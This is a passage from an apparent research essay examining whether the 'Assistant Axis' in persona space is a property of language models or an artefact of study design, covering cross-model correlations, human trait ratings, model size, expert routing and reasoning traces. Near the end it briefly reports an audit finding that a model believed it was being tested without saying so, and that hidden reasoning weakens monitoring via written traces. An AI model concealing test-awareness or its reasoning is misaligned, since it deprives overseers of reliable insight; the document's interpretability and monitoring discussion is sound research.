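| 275 roles | Qwen and Llama | above 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
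| 275 roles | Gemma with either | above 0.92 | below 0.61 | near 0 |
| 240 traits | Qwen and Llama | above 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 240 traits | Gemma with either | above 0.81 | above 0.70 | above 0.72 |
| 1,036 concepts | Qwen with either | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

Gemma received the same prompts as Qwen and Llama, but its roles are arranged differently on the components after the first. This is good evidence against a crude version of the artefact theory, in which the prompts alone determine the results.

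A milder version survives. Suppose a role's loading is the sum of a part that comes from the shared design, with variance $A$, and a part peculiar to the model, with variance $B$. If the peculiar parts are unrelated between two models, the correlation between their loadings is

$$r=\frac{A}{A+B}$$

A correlation of 0.92 requires $A$ to be 11.5 times as large as $B$, while 0.6 requires it to be 1.5 times as large. If every model adds about the same amount of its own variation to each component, a design with one strong contrast and several weak ones will produce high agreement on PC1 and lower agreement on later components. The design may therefore force agreement only on its strongest contrast, such as the one between ghosts and consultants.

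This would account for the roles, but a real axis common to all models would produce the same pattern. The other rows also show that models can agree on weak components. In the trait analysis, Qwen and Llama agreed better on PC3 than on PC1 or PC2. The sixth concept component in Llama accounts for only 3.7% of the total but still matches its counterpart in Qwen at 0.93 or more. The concept vectors are probably more precise than the role vectors, since each averages 1,000 stories on either side and every model read the same stories. In the Lu study, each model wrote its own answers, and a role vector could be based on as few as ten of them, which would make $B$ larger.

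Components that explain nearly equal variance can rotate into each other, which could also lower the agreement. But a swap or rotation of PC2 and PC3 alone doesn't fit the correlations. If Gemma's two components were Qwen's two rotated by 52 degrees, both pairs would correlate at about 0.61, whereas the PC3s are almost unrelated. Either more than two components are mixed, or Gemma really does differ. Lu's team compare only components with the same number. Correlating each of the first ten components in one model with each of the first ten in another would show whether Gemma has the collective-to-individual axis as a lower-ranked component.

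### Llama 3.1 70B

The exception is Llama 3.1 70B, whose PC1 was not clearly an assistant axis, unlike that of Llama 3.3 70B. Lu's team mention this in an appendix while discussing how PC1 steers base models, so it's easy to mistake it for a finding about base Llama. The appendix doesn't specify which version PC1 came from, but it was most likely Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, because the contrast vectors in those experiments came from instruct versions.

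Meta released Llama 3.3 70B only as an instruct model. Its size matches that of Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests but doesn't prove that Meta built both on the same base model. If so, the two models differ only in post-training, and post-training can determine whether closeness to the assistant ranks first among the principal components. That would weaken the idea that the axis owes its rank to pre-training, since both models would have inherited the same persona space.

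The exception also counts against a pure design artefact, since Llama 3.1 presumably went through the same roles, prompts and questions.

The difference may have a less interesting explanation. If the leading components in the Llama models have similar variances, a small change could move the assistant-like component from first place to second. Post-training also affects how often a model mentions being an AI while playing a role, which determines how many roles enter the analysis twice. *The Assistant Axis* reports neither the number of role vectors for Llama 3.1 nor what that model's PC1 measured. Correlating the loadings in the two Llamas could show whether the axes had only changed places. In that case, the correlation would be low between the two PC1s but high between PC1 in one model and PC2 in the other.

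The contrast vector from Llama 3.1 still had its usual effect on base Llama, so the direction seems to exist even where it isn't the leading component.

With this model included, PC1 looked like an assistant axis in three of the four instruct models the team examined. Even if the four were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share of models with such a PC1 would run from 19% to 99%.

### Fictional characters rated by people

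The agreement could also come from human writing rather than from the models or the study. People associate certain kinds of character with certain ways of talking, and models that learn from what people write will pick up those associations. Three models would then agree on how consultants differ from ghosts because people writing in English portray that difference fairly consistently.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (September 2026) tested a related idea with the traits of fictional characters. Geng and colleagues used an online quiz in which about 3.4 million volunteers gave 77 million ratings of characters such as Hermione Granger, on scales such as cowardly to brave. They counted two traits as similar if characters who scored high on one also tended to score high on the other, which gave them a table of how people think traits go together.

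They built a matching table from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each end of a scale, the model played five characters and responded to ten scenarios as each character, three times per scenario, for up to 150 responses. This produced 385 contrast vectors, one per scale, and they compared the two tables across all 73,920 pairs of traits.

The correlation was 0.765. Removing pairs that people treat as near-synonyms lowered it only to 0.708, so the match doesn't depend on pairs like "kind" and "caring". The two leading components of the model's directions, refinement and warmth (37% and 22% of the variance), also resemble two dimensions that psychologists found in 1968 in people's impressions of one another.

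Part of the match with the human ratings comes from the prompts, which named characters whom the raters had placed highest or lowest on each trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". This gave the model information from the ratings. On the 220 traits that could be tested both ways, the correlation was 0.775 with the names and 0.635 without them. The lower figure is the better estimate of how well the model matches the ratings by itself, and it is still far above chance.

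Geng and colleagues take the result as evidence that the structure is latent in language, and they expect other models trained on human text to converge on it. That seems plausible, though they tested only one model. The human raters never saw the model's text, so shared answers can't explain this match, though they might explain a match between models.

The model also matches people less closely than the models match each other. For a typical trait, its relations to other traits in the model correlated at 0.80 with those in people's ratings. The corresponding rank correlation between the three models that read identical stories was 0.987. Unreliable ratings can't explain much of this gap, since tables built from two random halves of the volunteers' sessions correlated at 0.998. The gap may come from shared text, differences between people and models, or the different lists of traits and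 concepts.

If the Assistant Axis has the same kind of origin, it is still something models represent, so calling it an artefact would be misleading. But it would reflect a cultural contrast between sober professionals and strange or dramatic characters, with the default assistant at one end because developers trained it to behave like a sober professional. That would be less surprising than models organising their characters around the assistant.

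The ratings support this reading only indirectly, because they cover traits rather than the 275 roles and neither of the two leading components is closeness to an assistant. For a better comparison, researchers could ask people to judge how similar the 275 roles are to one another, run a component analysis on the judgements, and correlate the PC1 loadings with those from the models. If people also put consultants at one end and ghosts at the other, the agreement between models would need no explanation specific to language models.

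### Two tests that could separate the explanations

One test is to cross several role lists with several models. Researchers would run every list on every model and see whether PC1 changes more when the list changes or when the model changes. Parts of this design already exist:

| List | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 roles | Closeness to the assistant | Closeness to the assistant | Closeness to the assistant | Something else |
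| 240 traits | Regulated or reactive | Regulated or reactive | Agreeable or antagonistic | Not reported |
| 75 social roles | Not tested | Social scale | Not tested | Social scale |

In Qwen 3 32B, changing the roles changed the leading axis. In the table's row for the 275 roles, the leading axis differed only for Llama 3.1. These results suggest that the role list influences the axis more than the model does, but the three lists also differed in prompt type and filtering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the roles. No published study seems to have tested every list on every model with everything else held fixed.

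A full version could use four lists from different sources and include the same 40 roles in each, so that researchers could compare these roles' loadings directly. If the axis is a property of the models, the 40 roles should keep their order on PC1 whichever other roles are in the list. If it depends on the list, their order should change with the list, and in much the same way in every model. Testing four lists on four models, with 275 roles per list, five prompts and 50 questions, would require 1.1 million responses, a little more than Lu's team generated for the roles in their three models.

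The other test checks whether the axis is already in the text. An embedding model doesn't play characters; it turns a passage into a single vector that represents its meaning. Researchers could feed all the answers that Gemma, Qwen and Llama wrote in their roles to an embedding model from an unrelated family, average the vectors for each role, and run the same component analysis. If the roles' loadings on the embedding PC1 correlated at around 0.9 with their loadings in the chat models, that would show that the axis can be recovered from the text alone.

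A partial correlation would show whether the chat models agree beyond what the text explains. If $A$ and $B$ are two chat models and $E$ is the embedding model, it is

$$r_{AB\cdot E}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AE}\,r_{BE}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AE}^2)(1-r_{BE}^2)}}$$

If two chat models correlate at $r_{AB}$ = 0.92 and each correlates with the embedding model at 0.8, their partial correlation controlling for the embedding model is 0.78, and most of their agreement remains unexplained. If each correlates with the embedding model at 0.95, the partial correlation falls to 0.18, which leaves little for a shared persona space to explain.

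No one seems to have published this test for persona space either. The concept stories come closest, because three models read identical text, but all three were chat models. In the same study, Scherbakov and colleagues found that counting words and word pairs was usually enough to tell a story about a concept from one about its opposite. But when they replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts, most of the vectors hardly changed direction. A word count would therefore be a useful extra baseline for the roles, but it is probably too crude to replace the embedding model.

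A high correlation with the embeddings would not prove that the chat models lack personas, because a model that represents itself as a ghost will write ghostly text, and the embedding of that text will reflect this. To find out how much of the order of the roles comes from the instructions alone, researchers could also embed the 1,375 system prompts without any answers. If the first component of those embeddings already ran from bards to consultants, the order would have been in the researchers' materials before the three models produced any text.

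## Model size, model type and the restriction to open weights

Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B come from three companies but are the same kind of model. All three are dense, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token. None reasoned in writing before answering, because Gemma and Llama were not trained to and Lu's team switched off Qwen's thinking mode. The team acknowledges that none was a frontier model, and recommends repeating the procedure on frontier, mixture-of-experts and reasoning models to learn about the assistant in products people commonly use. No one seems to have published such a rerun by early December 2026.

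The closest evidence comes from comparisons between small and large dense models, which suggest that larger models still have a leading component, but that it explains less of the variance.

### Variance in larger models

The component count in *The Assistant Axis* appears to grow with model size, from 4 for Gemma (27B) to 8 for Qwen (32B) and 19 for the 70B model. But Qwen has twice as many components as Gemma and is only about a fifth larger, so size can't be the whole explanation. The three models also come from different families, with different training data and post-training.

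Qin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the same 75 social roles, prompts and questions to a small and a large model from each of two families. They report PC1's share of the variance and the participation ratio, which they call the effective rank.

| Model | Layer | PC1's share | Effective rank | Effective rank without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 36 | 52.6% | 3.39 | 12 |
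| Qwen3-32B | 32 of 64 | 46.0% | 4.42 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 42.5% | 5.03 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 of 80 | 31.2% | 8.56 | 25 |

The last column follows from the two before it. If $p_1$ is PC1's share and $R$ is the effective rank, the effective rank of everything outside PC1 is

$$R_{\text{rest}}=\frac{(1-p_1)^2}{1/R-p_1^2}$$

In both families, PC1 explains a smaller share of the variance in the larger model, and the remaining variance is spread over more directions, so the larger models seem to distinguish the characters in more ways. PC1 still tracked social scale in both larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine similarity between the Granularity Axis and PC1 was 0.963, about the same as in the small model.

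Model family matters at least as much as size. PC1 has a smaller share in Llama 3.1 8B than in Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large. A researcher who had only those two models would conclude that PC1's share rises with size. This is a good reason not to infer a size trend from the counts of 4, 8 and 19.

Two model sizes per family are too few to show whether PC1's share would keep falling in larger models. Between the two sizes, the share falls by about 11 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters in Qwen and by about 12 in Llama. If the decline continued at that rate, PC1 would account for about 30% of the variance in a Qwen model with a trillion parameters and about 17% in a Llama model of that size. If the decline stopped at the largest models tested, the shares would stay at 46% in Qwen and 31% in Llama.

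The drops are also uncertain. The sampling error in Qwen3-8B's share, about 8.6 points, is larger than the difference between the two Qwen models, but much of it should cancel out in the comparison because both models played the same roles. PC1's share did fall for these 75 roles, though it is less clear whether it would fall for another 75. Resampling the roles many times, with the same sample for both models each time, would give a range for the difference.

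Testing more sizes would also help. Alibaba released Qwen 3 in six dense sizes, from 0.6B to 32B, so a researcher could run the 275 roles on all of them and compare six sizes instead of two. The smallest models may play the characters too poorly to be useful, and developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so the models may differ in training as well as size. The comparison would still provide much better evidence than exists now, since nobody seems to have compared sizes within a family using the original role list.

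If PC1's share of the variance keeps shrinking as models grow, the claim that one axis is the main one becomes less robust for large models. A component that explains 17% can't exceed the next one by as much as a component that explains 50% can, so a modest change to the role list could swap their order.

### Choosing comparable layers

Comparing models of different sizes also requires choosing a layer in each one, and the number of layers varies. Layer 18 is halfway through Qwen3-8B but less than a quarter of the way through Llama 3.1 70B. Qin's team therefore matched layers by relative depth, at 50% in both Qwen models and 56% in both Llama models. They fixed the layers for the large models before looking at the results, so they couldn't pick the layers that gave the best results.

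The order of the social levels hardly depended on the choice of layer, since it held at 59 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and at all 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. This is little evidence about PC1's share, which could vary from layer to layer while the levels stayed in order.

Relative depth is a convention, and two models may not perform the same computation at their halfway points. Depth seems to matter for personas. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Many Are My Names* reports 57 features shared by all the assigned personas at the first of three layers studied, 38 at the second and 22 at the third. Lu's team mapped the roles at the middle layer, but activation capping worked best later, at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. A convenient layer for mapping personas may not be the one where they most influence the answer.

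The overall arrangement of a model's emotion vectors can be similar across layers even when the principal components differ. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors at each of 14 layers, then compared the results across layers. The similarities were fairly stable from the early-middle layers onwards, but the direction for arousal (how intense an emotion is) was a mixture of PC2 and PC3 that varied with the layer. A researcher comparing PC2 in two models at slightly mismatched layers could easily mistake this variation for a difference between the models.

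Researchers could match layers better with the same kind of table. For 75 roles, each layer yields 2,775 pairwise similarities, which can be compared between models even though the models' coordinates can't. Researchers could then pair layer 18 of the small model with whichever layer of the large model has the most similar table. Plotting PC1's share at every layer of both models would be simpler still. If the large model's curve lies below the small model's throughout, the choice of layer can't explain the difference.

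### Open weights near the frontier

Companies that sell access to closed models normally return only text, so outsiders can map activations only in open-weight models. But open-weight models are no longer necessarily small or dense. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the leading American one. Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

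These benchmark gaps concern general ability, and a model that scores nearly as well as Claude could still organise its characters differently. Raschka also notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Still, outsiders can now study models that are much closer than Gemma 2 27B to those in commercial products.

The main obstacle is memory. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.2 terabytes and require 28 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each, whereas Llama 3.3 70B fits on two. Computation is less of a problem, because the work per token depends mainly on the active parameters, and Ergo has fewer of those than Llama. Storing the weights at lower precision would reduce the number of cards but slightly change the activations.

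A smaller design would reduce the computation further. Yoo and colleagues used 30 roles and 50 questions to recover a vector close to the published contrast vector for Qwen 3 32B. With five prompts per role, that design takes 7,500 responses instead of 330,000. It can't determine which component comes first across the original list, because that requires all 275 roles, but running all of them with 50 questions each would still take only 68,750 responses.

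### Routing between experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single multi-layer perceptron in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model studied in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, has 256 experts per layer. The router picks eight, and one more processes every token, so only about 3 billion of the 35 billion parameters are active at a time. In simplified form, a layer updates the activation $h$ like this:

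$$h \leftarrow h+E_{\text{shared}}(h)+\sum_{e\in\text{top 8}} g_e(h)\,E_e(h)$$

Here $E_e$ is an expert and $g_e$ is the weight that the router gives it.

The residual stream is still a single list of numbers, 2,048 of them in this model, so researchers can average activations and run the component analysis as before. But the role vectors of two characters may now differ partly because the model sent their words to different experts.

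Mixture-of-experts routing could make it harder to separate the persona from the text. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labels individual experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and at layer 4 many of the labels describe narrow kinds of content. One expert responds to fruit, vegetables and other food, another to variable names in computer code, and another to pop culture and entertainment. If a chef talks about food and a programmer about code, the router will send their words to different experts, whether or not the model represents the two as different people. These labels come from an early layer, though, and experts in later layers may specialize differently.

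Some experts seem to handle information about people. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) describes a feature in the same model that detects how much the intended audience already knows. A single expert at layer 25 received 52% of the tokens on which this feature was active. The feature concerns the reader rather than a character the model is playing, but the finding makes it more plausible that routing could vary with the persona.

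Routing also provides a second dataset with almost no extra computation. For every role, researchers could record the share of tokens sent to each expert and run the component analysis on those shares. If they used identical answers placed after different role prompts, the answers' vocabulary couldn't account for differences in routing. A leading component that ran from bards to consultants in both the activations and the routing would be stronger evidence than one found in the activations alone.

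Steering is likely to be less predictable in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a small push can make the router swap one for the other, which abruptly changes the next update to the model's activations. Researchers would have to check whether doubling the push still roughly doubles the effect.

The steering study of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B is the closest thing to a persona study in a mixture-of-experts model. Its subtitle summarizes the result as "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits", which suggests that directions for nominally different traits can overlap heavily in such a model, as they do in dense ones. But the study covers only five traits, so it can't show what the main axis across hundreds of characters would be.

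Choosing a layer is also complicated in this model because neighbouring layers can work in quite different ways. Three of every four layers use a recurrent mechanism, which carries forward a running summary of the text, and the fourth uses standard attention. A careful study would map both kinds of layer at similar depth before treating the model's middle layer as comparable to Llama's.

### Averaging over a reasoning trace

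A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. This is a problem for the averaging step because the trace can be much longer than the answer and may not be in character. For example, a model told to be a ghost might first plan, in plain prose, how a ghost would respond.

Suppose the ghost's answer is 300 tokens long and sits at 10 on some axis, while the trace sits at 0, the default assistant's position. With a trace of 1,000 tokens, the average over all tokens is 300 × 10/1,300, or about 2.3. With a trace of 5,000 tokens, it is about 0.6. The ghost appears closer to the assistant only because the trace is longer. If some characters need more planning than others, the persona map would partly reflect trace length.

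One solution is to leave out the reasoning trace, as Herrmann and colleagues did when they built vectors for reasoning styles in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by averaging over only the tokens after the trace. But this discards the part of the response that may determine how the model behaves, and such vectors can influence the reasoning itself. In one example, when the team steered the model towards an "arbiter" persona partway through a response, it committed to a solution and stopped reasoning.

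Making two maps, one from the traces and one from the answers, would be more informative. If the roles differ widely in the answers but lie close together near the default assistant in the traces, that would support the view that the assistant is acting. If the ghost role is as far from the assistant in the traces as in the answers, the persona probably extends beyond the final answer.

Researchers would also have to decide whether the judge sees the reasoning trace, and apply the same rule to every role. A model may mention being an AI in its trace but not in its answer, and on the original scale that mention is the difference between a grade of 2 and a grade of 3.

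Reasoning adds a lot of compute. At 300 tokens each, 330,000 answers total 99 million tokens. Generating a 3,000-token trace before every answer would raise the total elevenfold, to about 1.1 billion.

Qwen 3 32B would be an easy place to start, because the same weights can run with thinking on or off. A rerun with thinking on would keep the model, roles, prompts and questions the same, so if the default assistant's answers moved away from the edge of PC1, reasoning would be the cause. The test could not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because a model with an optional thinking mode has already had that training, and switching the mode off doesn't undo it.

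### What closed models allow

Outsiders can still map a closed model's outputs. Anthropic has done this for its own models, placing the values that Claude expresses in conversations on four axes, including warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. It used the axes to compare Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, and Claude in English with Claude in Arabic. Such a map can show that one model sounds warmer than another, but two models could occupy the same position for different internal reasons, and the map provides no direction for steering.

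Researchers could also have a closed model play the 275 roles and then feed its answers to an open model. The resulting activations would show how the open model represents the text, not what happened inside the closed one, but they would still provide a useful check. If a frontier model's answers, processed this way, no longer varied mainly from bards to consultants, it would be hard to argue that the published PC1 reflects a contrast that every capable model writes into its characters.

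Laboratories can examine the internal activity of their own closed models, and Anthropic has published a good deal of such work. Its study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the closest parallel to a persona map, and it shows that nearly the whole procedure works on a model that was at the frontier at the time. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, and subtracted the mean across emotions. PC1 accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. PC2 accounted for 15%. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on PC1 correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.81.

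The team was not surprised by this, because they expected that a simple embedding model might find a similar structure in the same stories. The same caution applies to personas.

The persona studies could also borrow a step from their procedure. The team ran Claude on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the leading components of its activations, and removed them from the emotion vectors to reduce the influence of unrelated content. For personas, the neutral text would have to vary in topic and format but not in character, or this step could remove part of the Assistant Axis.

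Anthropic's other publications are less closely related to mapping personas. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), the company describes a short, preliminary study of how a persona modifies the assistant's response, and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They also released trained versions for popular open models. A researcher could apply these to the role vectors to see whether the descriptions mention a character, a writing style or a topic, although they were trained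 on single activations and may do worse on averages.

According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into monitoring activations. A persona direction is an obvious candidate to monitor, but Anthropic has described the Assistant Axis only in open-weight models, and no laboratory seems to have published a map of prompted characters in a closed one.

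A laboratory could publish the essential results without releasing any weights. The comparison between Gemma, Qwen and Llama used only each role's loading on a component, which is 275 numbers per component if each role has one vector. If a laboratory published those numbers for a frontier model, along with PC1's share of the variance and the position of the default assistant, outsiders could check whether the model arranges the same characters in the same way.
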